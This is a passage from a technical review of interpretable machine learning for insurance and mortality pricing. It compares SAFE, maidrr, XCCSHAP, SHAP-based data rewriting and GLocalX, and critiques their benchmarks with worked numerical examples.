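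This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each dataset counts four times, and all the results come from a single split into training and test data. Gosiewska and colleagues also tried 25 penalties for each black box and, as they acknowledge, chose the one that performed best on the test data. They tested the plain model only once, so the comparison favors the SAFE model. Some margins are small enough for this to matter. The accuracies for the teaching evaluation data match a test set of 38 cases, so the logistic regression's improvement from 84.2% to 86.8% is one more correct prediction.

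SAFE probably reduced the mean squared error of a plain linear regression on all five regression datasets, by factors of 1.3 to 105. XGBoost did better still on the yacht and energy efficiency data. The results are labelled as each model's error divided by the plain model's, which would mean that SAFE made the error 65 times larger on Warsaw apartment prices and 105 times larger on the yacht data. But Gosiewska and colleagues write that the SAFE model beat XGBoost on three of the five datasets, which fits the numbers only if higher is better, so they probably divided the plain model's error by the other model's.

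In their 2020 benchmark, Gosiewska and Biecek fixed both flaws. They used 30 datasets with ten splits each and set the penalty with an information criterion, a formula that weighs the fit against the number of cuts without using test data. They applied SAFE to three black boxes: a boosted model with default settings, a tuned boosted model, and a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes. Wilcoxon rank-sum tests found no significant difference in AUC between the black boxes and the logistic regressions built from them, with p-values from 0.109 to 0.458.

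However, a rank-sum test ignores which scores belong to the same dataset. Average AUCs ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 across datasets, and a spread that wide can hide a small but consistent loss. When the published averages were paired by dataset, the SAFE model had a lower AUC than the tuned boosted model on 22 datasets and the same AUC, to two decimals, on the other 8. The median loss was 0.01, but a few large losses raised the mean to 0.04. Compared with a plain logistic regression, the same SAFE model had a higher AUC on 9 datasets, an equal AUC on 6 and a lower AUC on 15.

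The table shows some of the largest gains and losses, as average AUCs over the ten splits.

| Dataset | Plain logistic regression | Tuned boosted model | SAFE from boosted model | SVM | SAFE from SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| EEG eye state | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Credit risk | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Scene | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
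| Tic-tac-toe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Monk's problem 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

On the electricity and EEG data, SAFE recovered more than half of the boosted model's lead over plain logistic regression. On tic-tac-toe, plain logistic regression scored 1.00, and SAFE made it much worse. The likely cause is that SAFE merged categories. Each square holds a cross, a nought or nothing, and a model that can't distinguish two of these can't reliably predict who won. Missing interactions can't be the reason, because the plain logistic regression had none either.

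The boosted models in this benchmark used trees with a single split, which cannot represent interactions. Their PD curves therefore contain nearly everything they learned, so where SAFE performs worse than these models, the grouping must be mostly responsible. This also makes them an easier test for SAFE than the boosted models insurers would normally use.

Gosiewska and Biecek illustrate the gain in readability with one split of the credit data. On that split, the plain logistic regression had 49 parameters and an AUC of 0.78, while the SAFE version had 25 parameters and an AUC of 0.79. Over all ten splits, the plain model had the higher average AUC, 0.79 compared with 0.77 for SAFE, but the SAFE model is still easier to read. For example, the odds (apparently of being a bad credit risk) are 1.8 times as high for a loan of 12 to 30 months as for a loan of up to 12 months, and 3.0 times as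 high for a longer loan.

*Simpler is better* (2021), the journal version by Gosiewska, Kozak and Biecek, calls the black box the "supervisor" and claims that analysts can very often simplify complex models without reducing their performance. The 2020 results support this for a typical dataset, if a loss of 0.01 is acceptable. Analysts should always fit a plain logistic regression for comparison, since in those results it was better than the SAFE model on half of the datasets.

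### How maidrr works

maidrr applies the same idea but chooses the groups by minimizing an explicit loss, and it can add interactions. Henckaerts and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. Compute the PD curve of every feature and group its values.
2. Drop any feature whose values all end up in one group.
3. For each pair of remaining features, compute the H-statistic, which measures how much of their joint effect the two separate curves fail to explain. Keep the strongest pairs.
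4. For each of these pairs, subtract the two separate PD effects from the joint PD effect, and group the combinations of values by what is left. Drop any pair whose combinations all end up in one group.
5. Fit a GLM to the recorded outcomes, using the groups as categories.

Suppose a feature takes $m$ values. Let $z_q$ be the PD at value $q$, let $w_q$ be the proportion of rows with that value, and let $\tilde z_q$ be the average PD of the group to which it belongs. maidrr chooses the number of groups $k$ that minimizes

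$$\sum_{q=1}^{m} w_q\,(z_q - \tilde z_q)^2 + \lambda \log_{10} k.$$

The sum measures how much detail of the curve the grouping loses. The second term penalizes additional groups, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Moving from one group to two adds $0.301\lambda$ to the penalty, and moving from two to three adds a further $0.176\lambda$.

For each $k$, maidrr finds the groups by dynamic programming. In the best division of a list into $k$ groups, the values before the last group are themselves divided in the best way into $k-1$ groups. The algorithm therefore solves short lists first, stores the results and uses them for longer lists. It always finds the best grouping for a given curve and returns the same one on every run, unlike ordinary k-means clustering, whose result can depend on a random starting point. A group can combine any values of an unordered feature, such as vehicle make, but only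 neighboring values of an ordered one, such as age.

For example, an ordered feature might have four equally common values, with PDs of 0.10, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.16 claims per policy. Cutting it into two groups after the first or third value leaves a sum of squared deviations of 0.0014, while cutting after the second leaves 0.0001. The cut after the second value is best, and multiplying by each value's weight of 1/4 gives an error of 0.000025. The table compares every number of groups.

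| Groups | Error | Loss with λ = 0.001 | Loss with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000650 | 0.000650 | **0.000650** |
| 2 | 0.000025 | **0.000326** | 0.003035 |
| 3 | 0.0000125 | 0.000490 | 0.004784 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.000602 | 0.006021 |

With λ = 0.001, maidrr sorts the feature's four values into two groups. With λ = 0.01, it puts them all in one group and so drops the feature, although the black box predicts 60% more claims at the highest value than at the lowest. The switch from two groups to one happens at a λ of about 0.0021. When λ is below about 0.00008, all four values stay separate.

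The weights also affect which features maidrr drops. Suppose that the two low-risk values each cover 49% of policies and the two high-risk values 1% each. The error with one group falls to 0.000074, so maidrr drops the feature even with λ = 0.001. Drivers with the high-risk values then pay the same as everyone else, although the black box predicts nearly 50% more claims for them. Henckaerts and colleagues chose the weights to approximate common values closely. The maidrr tutorial shows the loss without weights, but the package code, maidrr (2023), includes them.

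An analyst can choose λ by five-fold cross-validation. For each candidate value, the analyst fits the GLM on four fifths of the policies, measures its error on the remaining fifth against recorded claims rather than the black box's predictions, and repeats this until each fifth has been used for testing. All the single features can share one λ because their PD curves are all in units of predicted claims. The interactions use a second λ. In the six insurance portfolios that Henckaerts and colleagues studied, the best λ for single features was between 0.00000013 and 0.00016, which allows much finer groups than in the example above. They capped the number of groups at 15 per feature.

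The grouping was most useful for features with many categories. In one portfolio, maidrr reduced 41 vehicle makes to 11 groups. In others, it reduced 80 Belgian postcode areas to 10 groups and 96 French departments to 15. In the Belgian portfolio, it dropped the driver's sex, which the black box hardly used.

The interaction step can put very different drivers in the same group. In the earlier example with three policyholders, the average prediction was 13 claims per 100 policies. Youth adds 7 and a high-power engine adds 1, so the curves give 21 claims for young drivers with high-power engines. The black box predicts 24, a correction of +3. For older drivers with low-power engines, the curves give 3 claims and the black box predicts 6, also a correction of +3. maidrr would group these two combinations because their corrections match. But a GLM for claim counts normally multiplies effects,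 so the group's single coefficient changes both rates by the same percentage rather than by 3 claims.

The final GLM's predictions are easy to check by hand. The reference driver in the price table described at the beginning is an older man with no distance limit in a medium-to-high-risk region, and his predicted claim frequency is 9.07%. Being young multiplies this by 1.09, and living in the highest-risk region multiplies it by 1.26. Apart from rounding, the result matches the table's highest rate for young men, 12.45%.

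### Interactions that flat curves hide

A feature can have a flat PD curve and still determine every prediction. Let the black box be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, where each feature is +1 or −1, both values are equally common, and the features are independent. The PD of the first feature is

$$\mathrm{PD}_1(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v\,x_2^{(i)} = v\,\bar x_2 = 0,$$

because the average of $x_2$ is zero. The curve of the second feature is flat for the same reason.

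When a feature's curve is flat, putting all its values in one group loses no detail and incurs no penalty, so maidrr drops both features for any positive λ. It then looks for interactions only among the features it kept, so it never examines this pair. The resulting GLM has only an intercept, so it explains none of the variation in the black box's predictions. If maidrr had examined the pair, the interaction step would have reproduced the black box exactly with two groups, one for matching signs and one for opposite signs.

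The order of the steps causes this failure, so an analyst can avoid it. The maidrr tutorial shows how to run the steps separately and either name the pairs by hand or rank all pairs by the H-statistic before any grouping. Hall's plots of individual cases would also reveal the problem, since half of the curves would rise and half would fall.

SAFE has no such remedy, because it transforms one feature at a time. Its developers mention interactions only as a possible extension. The first monk's problem, a standard benchmark included in the table above, shows the effect. A case is positive if its first two attributes are equal or if its fifth attribute has a particular value. The SVM learned this rule and scored 1.00. If all combinations of values are equally common, a model that has learned the rule has flat PD curves for the first two attributes, because no value of one makes a match with the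 other more likely. The SAFE model built from the SVM scored 0.71, about the same as a plain logistic regression.

An ordinary tree surrogate can have the same problem. When the black box is $x_1 x_2$, splitting first on either feature does not reduce the error, so an algorithm that chooses one split at a time may not split at all.

Exact cancellation is rare in real data. If both features are +1 in 60% of rows, each PD curve runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and maidrr keeps both features unless λ is above about 0.13. Partial cancellation is more common. If the effect of engine power is large for young drivers and slightly negative for older ones, the PD curve for power may be nearly flat, and maidrr might then drop engine power for everyone.

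### Correlated features

Henckaerts and colleagues compared PD with accumulated local effects (ALE) to check whether the impossible combinations that enter PD curves affect their groups. In the French portfolio they used, a vehicle's weight, value, top speed and horsepower are strongly correlated with each other and negatively correlated with its age. For all five features, the two curves were very similar where there were many observations, but one was sometimes higher than the other where there were few.

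Henckaerts and colleagues argue that these differences hardly matter, because maidrr uses the curves only for grouping and gives little weight to rare values. This is reasonable, but they compared only the curves, not the groups or GLMs built from them. A shift in just part of a curve can move a value into another group. They also checked only one black box, and another type of model might make stranger predictions for impossible vehicles. An analyst can test whether the differences matter by grouping the values once with each kind of curve and comparing the two resulting GLMs.

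### maidrr on six insurance portfolios

Henckaerts and colleagues compared the maidrr GLM with two surrogates fitted to the boosted model's predictions, a linear model and a tree with at most four levels of splits. They measured accuracy by the Poisson deviance. For recorded claims $y_i$ and predicted claims $\mu_i$, this is

$$D = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \ln\frac{y_i}{\mu_i} - (y_i - \mu_i)\Big],$$

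where the logarithmic term counts as zero for a policy without claims. Lower values are better. The table gives the percentage by which each simple model's deviance exceeds the boosted model's, and the $R^2$ of its predictions with respect to the boosted model's predictions.

| Portfolio | Extra deviance: maidrr GLM | Tree | Linear | $R^2$: maidrr GLM | Tree | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
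| ausprivauto | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.22% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| bemtpl | 0.49% | 1.68% | 1.15% | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| freMPL | 1.80% | 4.82% | 18.39% | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| freMTPL | 0.92% | 2.66% | 6.35% | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| norauto | 0.03% | 0.28% | 0.07% | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| pricingame | 0.48% | 2.13% | 2.53% | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.64% | 1.97% | 4.79% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

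The GLM had the lowest deviance of the three simple models on every portfolio. It also had the highest fidelity to the boosted model, both on average and on every portfolio except ausprivauto, even though it was the only one fitted to the claims rather than to the boosted model's predictions. The linear model's average deviance loss was high mainly because of one portfolio, freMPL.

Most of the deviance in claim data is chance that no model can predict, so even a deviance loss below 1% can be a sizable share of what features contribute. The tutorial for maidrr fits a GLM to the Belgian portfolio, bemtpl, that reduces the deviance by 3% compared with a model without features. Relative to this 3%, the maidrr GLM's loss of 0.49% is about a sixth of what features can contribute, and the tree's loss of 1.68% is more than half. Both shares are probably somewhat too high, since the tutorial's GLM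 did not use postcodes and the boosted model did.

Fidelity was lowest on freMTPL, the largest portfolio, with 677,925 policies. An $R^2$ of 0.78 means that the GLM did not reproduce 22% of the variation in the boosted model's predictions. The two models can therefore give noticeably different predictions for the same driver, and Henckaerts and colleagues compare them on three invented profiles.

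Henckaerts and colleagues used cross-validation to tune both the boosted model and λ, but they describe no separate test set, so the figures in the table appear to come from the same policies used to fit the models. This usually overstates the boosted model's accuracy more than the GLM's, because the boosted model is more flexible. The GLM may therefore lose less accuracy on new policies than the table suggests, though only a test on held-out policies could confirm this.

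The models also differed in size. A tree with four levels of splits has at most 16 leaves, while the GLM for norauto distinguishes 96 kinds of driver. Part of the GLM's advantage may therefore come from its size rather than from the PD curves. Comparing it with a GLM whose groups an actuary chose without a black box would be more informative, but the study does not include that comparison.

### Curves and interactions on mortality data

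Luteijn, Tam and Fan (2026), in *Bridging transparency and predictive power*, make a comparison closer to this one. They predicted deaths among holders of US term life insurance, using data with 273,402 claims from 2012 to 2019. Their baseline models had no interactions, but they did include curves for features such as age, which the analysts had fitted without a black box. They compared these baselines with three ways of using XGBoost:

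- **A GLM informed by XGBoost.** The analyst plots SHAP values against each feature and uses the plots to choose the GLM's curves. For example, the plot for age led them to let the curve bend at 25, 33, 45, 55 and 70.
- **Interaction detection.** XGBoost learns what the baseline missed, and the analyst adds the strongest interactions it finds and refits the simple model.
- **An interpretable boosted linear model (IBLM).** XGBoost corrects a basic GLM, and SHAP values convert the corrections into adjustments to the GLM's coefficients.

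Luteijn and colleagues tested every model on a random 20% of the data and, separately, on the 2018 and 2019 data after training on earlier years. The table shows how much each model reduced average Poisson deviance compared with a standard mortality table, so higher is better. A generalized additive model (GAM) is like a GLM but fits a smooth curve for each numerical feature.

| Model | Random test set | 2018–2019 |
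|---|---|---|
| Baseline GLM | 0.0466 | 0.0373 |
| GLM informed by XGBoost | 0.0491 | 0.0378 |
| GLM with detected interactions | 0.0537 | 0.0388 |
| Baseline GAM | 0.0469 | 0.0368 |
| GAM with detected interactions | 0.0545 | 0.0410 |
| IBLM (trees of depth 3) | 0.0516 | 0.0323 |
| XGBoost, starting from the baseline GAM | 0.0563 | 0.0436 |

Using XGBoost to choose the curves increased the GLM's improvement over the standard table by 5% on the random test set and by 1% on the later years. Adding the detected interactions increased it by 15% and 4%. For the GAM, adding interactions gave increases of 16% and 11%, about 80% and 60% of XGBoost's gain over the same baseline. The IBLM did worse than all the baselines on the later years, although Luteijn and colleagues write in their appraisal that all three approaches beat the baselines. They suspect that its XGBoost component could not extrapolate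 the calendar-year effect.

These results suggest that effect curves from a black box add little when the analyst already fits good curves, and that interactions are more valuable. They are indirect evidence about SAFE and maidrr, because Luteijn and colleagues left methods that group values for future work and used SHAP plots, not PD curves, for their informed GLM. That model's performance also depended on the analyst's skill at reading the plots. Still, SAFE's benchmarks compare it with models that had no feature engineering, so they probably overstate how much it would add to an experienced actuary's work.

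A curve for a single feature can hide that feature's interaction with another. People who have just passed a medical check tend to have low mortality, which rises over the years as the check becomes outdated. In the mortality data, the GAM showed this pattern for policies above $100,000 but hardly at all for smaller ones, presumably because US insurers check those applicants less thoroughly. A PD curve for policy age averages the two groups, so an analyst who grouped policies by that curve alone would give small policies a discount in their early years that their mortality does not justify.

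## Building the simple model from per-prediction attributions

SHAP values can reveal an interaction that a PD curve averages away. In the earlier example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, each feature is +1 or −1 and both PD curves are flat. Fixing $x_1$ alone leaves the average prediction at 0, and fixing $x_2$ as well moves it to $x_1 x_2$. The feature fixed second is therefore credited with the whole change, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of $x_1 x_2 / 2$. Its absolute value is always 0.5, so an analyst using SHAP values will not mistake either feature for irrelevant.

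An analyst who has computed SHAP values for thousands of cases can use them to select features, group cases that the black box treats alike, or rewrite the data before training a new model. A related approach merges rules that each explain a single prediction.

### Selecting features

To select features, the analyst averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases, keeps the $k$ features with the highest averages, and fits a small model using only those. Without absolute values, positive and negative values can cancel, as in the example above.

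The ranking can still miss features that matter. Suppose a suspended licence adds 12 claims per 100 policies to a black box's prediction, and 1% of drivers have one. The SHAP value is about +11.9 for those drivers and −0.1 for everyone else, so the average absolute value is only about 0.24. A feature that moves every prediction up or down by 0.5 ranks higher, although it never changes any prediction by much. Correlated features can also rank too low because they split their importance. If a black box spreads a total importance of 6 evenly over three near-copies of the same feature, each gets 2, and an unrelated feature with an importance of 3 ranks ahead of all of them.

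Karim, Shajalal and colleagues (2022) tested the same design with a different feature ranking in *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for High Dimensional Datasets*. Their black box is a neural network that compresses the features before classifying each case. They rank features by the weights of an attention layer, which learns how much emphasis to give each input, and check the top ones by changing their values and measuring the effect on the predictions. They then train a decision tree, a random forest or an XGBoost model on the top $k$ features. They call these models surrogates but train them on the true labels, which makes them shifted models by the earlier definition. The table shows the models' fidelity to the network.

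| Dataset | Features | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (33 tumour types) | 20,531 | 91.3% | 92.3% | 93.5% |
| Indoor location | 523 | 86.2% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Health advice | 123 | 88.4% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Forest cover type | 54 | 90.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% |

The tree agrees with the network on 91% of cases without using most of the 20,531 genes, which is a good result. XGBoost, which is itself hard to read, gains only about two percentage points. But Karim and colleagues do not compare these models with a tree fitted to all the features, or to $k$ features chosen without the network. Ordinary trees already ignore most features, so we cannot tell from the fidelity figures how much the selection helped.

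### Grouping cases with XCCSHAP

Pensa, Crombach and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost*, divide the cases into groups and fit a small tree to each group, using the features that matter most in that group rather than a single list of top features for every case. One of the motivating examples for their method, XCCSHAP, is a car insurer whose customers complain of discrimination. The insurer could search the trees for paths that depend on a protected feature.

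The method has five steps:

1. Compute the SHAP values of every training case. A classifier has one set of values per class, so take each feature's largest absolute value over the classes. Then divide by the largest result in that case, so that its most important feature scores 1.
2. Put the scores in a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature, and group the rows and columns at the same time. This is called co-clustering.
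3. For each group of cases, keep the features whose average score is at least the average of their feature group.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree to each group of cases, with XGBoost's predicted classes as the target.
5. For a new case, compute its SHAP values, find the group whose pattern of scores it matches best, and follow that group's tree.

The co-clustering maximizes a version of Goodman and Kruskal's $\tau$, a measure of association from 1954. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of all the scores in the table that falls in case group $i$ and feature group $j$, and let $p_{i\cdot}$ and $p_{\cdot j}$ be the totals for each group. The quantity is

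$$\hat\tau = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{p_{ij}^2}{p_{\cdot j}} - \sum_i p_{i\cdot}^2 .$$

An invented example with four drivers shows what it measures.

| Driver | Age | Power | Region | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Suppose that drivers 1 and 2 form one group and drivers 3 and 4 the other, while age is grouped with power and region with distance. The scores add up to 8, half from each group of drivers. Someone who draws a random unit of importance and guesses which group of drivers it came from, in proportion to the groups' shares, is wrong 50% of the time. If they know that the unit belongs to age or power, 85% of which comes from drivers 1 and 2, the error falls to $2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 = 25.5\%$. The reduction of 0.245 is $\hat\tau$. Pairing driver 1 with driver 3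 and driver 2 with driver 4 gives a $\hat\tau$ of zero, because knowing the feature group then doesn't improve the guess.

The algorithm chooses the number of groups itself, but its result depends on where it starts. Pensa and colleagues run it 30 times and keep the grouping with the highest $\hat\tau$.

The rule for keeping features compares each feature only with the others in its feature group, so it can keep a feature that hardly matters and drop one that does. Among drivers 1 and 2, age has an average score of 1.0 and power 0.7. Their group's average is 0.85, so the tree for these drivers gets age but not power. Region has an average score of 0.2 and distance 0.1, so region passes their group's average of 0.15. The tree can therefore split on region but not on power. The rule also gives each tree at least one feature from every group, unless all the scores in that group are zero.

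To place a new case, XCCSHAP adds up its scores in each feature group, $s_j$, and gives case group $i$ a similarity that simplifies to

$$\sigma_i = \sum_j s_j \left( \frac{p_{ij}}{p_{\cdot j}} - p_{i\cdot} \right).$$

A driver with 1.2 on age and power and 0.6 on region and distance gets $1.2 \times 0.35 - 0.6 \times 0.35 = 0.21$ for the first group and −0.21 for the second, so XCCSHAP uses the first group's tree.

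XCCSHAP cannot replace XGBoost, because this routing step uses the new driver's SHAP values, which come from XGBoost. An insurer that switched off XGBoost would not know which tree to use. Pensa and colleagues therefore call the trees a "companion model". The method also checks the tree's prediction against XGBoost's. If the tree predicts a different class, the method discards the tree's path and returns the raw SHAP values as the explanation.

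Routing also limits what people can learn from the trees alone. A path such as "under 26 and in a high-risk region" applies only to drivers in that tree's group, and the group is not defined by conditions on age, region or any other feature. An auditor who finds a suspicious path has to run XGBoost and compute SHAP values to find out which customers it affects.

### How well XCCSHAP performs

Pensa and colleagues tested XCCSHAP on 20 public classification datasets, using 70% of each for training and 30% for testing. They compared it with MaSDT and XGBTA, two methods that can classify a new case without querying XGBoost. MaSDT groups similar training cases by their features and fits a shallow tree to each group. XGBTA prunes the XGBoost ensemble, extracts representative combinations of conditions from it, and builds a single tree from those.

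The table shows some of the results and the averages over all 20 datasets. Path length is the average number of conditions a test case passes through.

| Dataset | Fidelity: XCCSHAP | XGBTA | MaSDT | Path length: XCCSHAP | XGBTA | MaSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 93.9% | 96.0% | 93.7% | 3.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Bank marketing | 92.1% | 89.2% | 92.3% | 5.9 | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| Breast cancer | 90.5% | 77.4% | 88.1% | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
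| Car evaluation | 96.3% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 2.0 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| Heart disease | 62.2% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 4.4 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Image segmentation | 95.2% | 87.3% | 76.2% | 0.9 | 7.9 | 2.3 |
| Yeast | 80.5% | 76.7% | 76.5% | 2.5 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.1% | 89.8% | 88.4% | 2.5 | 7.1 | 2.7 |

Counting ties, XCCSHAP had the highest fidelity on 11 datasets, XGBTA on 8 and MaSDT on 5. XCCSHAP's fidelity was statistically significantly higher than MaSDT's but not XGBTA's. Its paths were significantly shorter than XGBTA's but not MaSDT's. XCCSHAP also needed fewer trees than MaSDT, an average of 4.1 compared with 7.25. On the Adult data, XCCSHAP took 17 minutes to build, compared with at most 3 minutes for MaSDT and more than 53 hours for XGBTA.

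The path lengths make XCCSHAP look simpler than it is, because they leave out the routing. Image segmentation has seven classes, and XCCSHAP reproduced XGBoost's choice among them 95% of the time with an average of 0.9 conditions. One yes-or-no condition can separate only two classes, so the routing must have done most of the separating. Different classes probably depend on different features, in which case the pattern of SHAP values nearly determines XGBoost's answer before the tree tests any condition. XGBTA's 7.9 conditions, by contrast, cover the whole decision, starting from the features.

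On the heart disease data, the trees disagreed with XGBoost on 38% of test cases, so the explanations for those cases would be raw SHAP values. The Adult dataset normally has two classes, income above or below $50,000, but Pensa and colleagues list four and report an XGBoost accuracy of only 59%. This is probably because some of the dataset's labels end in a full stop, which splits each class in two. If so, the trees' fidelity on Adult partly reflects how well they reproduced XGBoost's predictions of whether a label ends in a full stop.

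In December 2025, Pensa, Crombach and colleagues extended the method to random forests in *Explaining Random Forest and XGBoost with Shallow Decision Trees*. They still co-cluster SHAP values and build a shallow tree for each group, and they again report competitive fidelity and better readability than recent alternatives. The method still explains only classifiers, so an insurer would have to divide predicted claim rates into risk classes before using it.

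### Rewriting the data and retraining

People who read an explanation usually look only at the few features with the largest attributions, but the black box might make a different prediction if given only those features. In *Streamlining models with explanations in the learning loop*, Lomuscio, Bajardi and colleagues (2023) try to fix this by training a new model on data rewritten so that only the locally important features stand out. They propose two ways to rewrite the data.

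*Iterative Dataset Weighting* (IDW) multiplies every feature value by its absolute SHAP value. If $D_0$ is the original data table and $E_0$ the table of SHAP values, the new table is

$$D_1 = |E_0| \odot D_0,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The analyst rescales each column by its standard deviation, trains a new model on the result, and can repeat the procedure with that model's SHAP values. *Targeted Replacement Values* (TRV) keeps the $K$ features with the largest absolute SHAP values in each case and overwrites the others with a neutral value. For a numerical feature, the neutral value is the median among cases in which the feature had an absolute SHAP value below 0.01.

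Both methods need features coded so that zero means "nothing unusual". Lomuscio and colleagues therefore standardize numerical features to average zero, and code yes-or-no features as +1 and −1. TRV's neutral value for a yes-or-no feature is 0, halfway between those codes.

As an invented example, let $a$ be +1 for young drivers and −1 for older ones, $p$ be +1 for high engine power and −1 for low, and $d$ be +1 for no distance limit and −1 for a limit. The black box predicts

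$$f = 10 + 4a + 2p + 2d + 2ap$$

claims per 100 policies. If all eight combinations are equally common, the average prediction is 10, and the interaction $2ap$ splits evenly between age and power. The SHAP values are then $4a + ap$ for age, $2p + ap$ for power and $2d$ for distance. The table shows both rewritings for three drivers, before any rescaling and with $K = 2$.

| Driver | Features $(a, p, d)$ | Prediction | SHAP values | IDW | TRV |
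|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: young, high power, no limit | (1, 1, 1) | 20 | (5, 3, 2) | (5, 3, 2) | (1, 1, 0) |
| B: young, low power, no limit | (1, −1, 1) | 12 | (3, −3, 2) | (3, −3, 2) | (1, −1, 0) |
| C: older, high power, limit | (−1, 1, −1) | 4 | (−5, 1, −2) | (−5, 1, −2) | (−1, 0, −1) |

Lomuscio and colleagues tested both methods on four two-class datasets, Cancer (30 features after preprocessing), HeartRisk (15), Kidney (37) and Student (43). The black box and each new model were neural networks with one hidden layer. The new models learned from the true labels, so they are shifted models. Their explanations can be simpler than the original's, but the models themselves are no easier for people to read.

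They present the results mainly as charts. With IDW, accuracy hardly changed on Cancer and Kidney, but it fell on HeartRisk and Student as the number of rounds rose to four. TRV preserved accuracy better and dropped noticeably only on Student. They tried values of $K$ from 3 to 20 and consider the low values especially relevant because an earlier user study found that readers lose interest after about four features.

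Compactness here is the fraction of features with an absolute SHAP value below 0.01 in the new model. IDW increased it on all four datasets, and TRV also increased it substantially. On HeartRisk, the network relied on about 4 of the 15 features after four rounds of IDW, and on about 6 with TRV at $K = 3$. Part of such a gain can come from less confident predictions, which lie closer to the average. Their SHAP values tend to be smaller, so more of these values fall below a fixed threshold.

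The fairness tests compared men and women on HeartRisk and Student, the two datasets where this was possible. They measured the gaps in false positive rates, true positive rates, and how often positive and negative predictions were correct. These gaps varied somewhat, but neither method changed them significantly.

Lomuscio and colleagues also trained a network on $K$ features chosen once for the whole dataset by a standard statistical filter, which scores features against the labels without using SHAP values. This network was about as accurate as IDW and TRV. This is probably the most useful result for practice, because a network that receives only $K$ features cannot have more than $K$ non-zero attributions, and using it requires neither the old network nor SHAP. IDW and TRV have the advantage that they can use different features for different cases.

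### Whether the rewritten inputs leak the old model's answer

Lomuscio and colleagues use SHAP values from the old network to rewrite the test set as well as the training set. The test set must be rewritten because the new network was trained only on rewritten inputs, but this means every input to the new network contains information about the old network's prediction.

In the example with three drivers, the leak is complete. The IDW rows equal the SHAP values, so adding the three numbers in driver A's row to the average of 10 gives 20, the black box's exact prediction. A linear model could therefore reproduce this black box from the rewritten data, because the rewritten inputs already include the effect of the interaction. That interaction prevents any linear model from reproducing the black box from $a$, $p$ and $d$.

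This happens whenever the features are coded as +1 and −1 and each one always pushes the prediction in the same direction. If $c_j$ is +1 for a feature that raises the prediction when it is +1, and −1 for a feature that lowers it, then

$$x_j\,|\phi_j| = c_j\,\phi_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_j c_j\, x_j\,|\phi_j| = \sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \phi_0,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average prediction. A linear model can learn the signs $c_j$ as weights, and dividing each column by its standard deviation only changes the size of those weights. For numerical features the leak is less direct, because a large rewritten value can come from an unusual value or from a large attribution.

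TRV discards the sizes of the SHAP values, but the positions of the zeros still carry information. In the example, power has an absolute SHAP value of 3 for young drivers and 1 for older ones, while distance always has 2. With $K = 2$, TRV therefore sets distance to zero for every young driver and power to zero for every older one. A model given only the power and distance columns could infer a driver's age group from which one is zero.

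The old network never used the test labels, so they do not leak. The reported accuracy is therefore a fair estimate for the whole pipeline of old network, SHAP calculation and new network. However, it does not show that the new network can classify a case from a few feature values alone, which Lomuscio and colleagues set out to test, because the new network may be classifying partly from the old one's attributions.

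The size of this effect in their experiments is unclear. In the Student data, 30 of the 43 preprocessed features have the +1 and −1 coding that makes the leak most direct, yet accuracy fell there. Had the new network fully recovered the old one's predictions, its accuracy would not have fallen, so the leak was at most partial. An analyst could measure the leak by training a model on only the positions of TRV's zeros, without any feature values. If that model predicted the labels well, the zeros would be contributing to the new network's accuracy. The network trained on one fixed set of features has no such leak, so its similar accuracy is better evidence that a few features are enough on these datasets.

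Even without a leak, the new network could not replace the old one, because each new applicant would still require a prediction from the old network, a SHAP calculation that queries it many times, and then a prediction from the new network.

### Merging local rules into a global set

A model that people can use without the black box has to take ordinary feature values as inputs, and rules can do this. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced LORE, which explains one prediction with a rule. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate artificial cases similar to the one being explained, fits a small decision tree to the black box's predictions for them, and takes the rule from the tree. It also finds changes to the original case that would reverse the prediction.

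Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, merge thousands of such rules into a short list that imitates the whole black box:

1. Treat each local rule as a separate rule set.
2. Find the two most similar sets. The similarity is the number of cases that both sets cover, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. Two sets that cover 40 and 50 cases and share 30 have a similarity of $30/60 = 0.5$.
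3. Merge the two sets, using a random batch of 128 cases to find out which rules overlap. *Join* overlapping rules that predict the same class, and *cut* those that predict different classes.
4. Keep the merged set if it is at least as good by an information criterion that weighs fidelity against the average length of the rules. Otherwise, try the next most similar pair.
5. Stop when no merge is worthwhile, and discard the rules with low fidelity.

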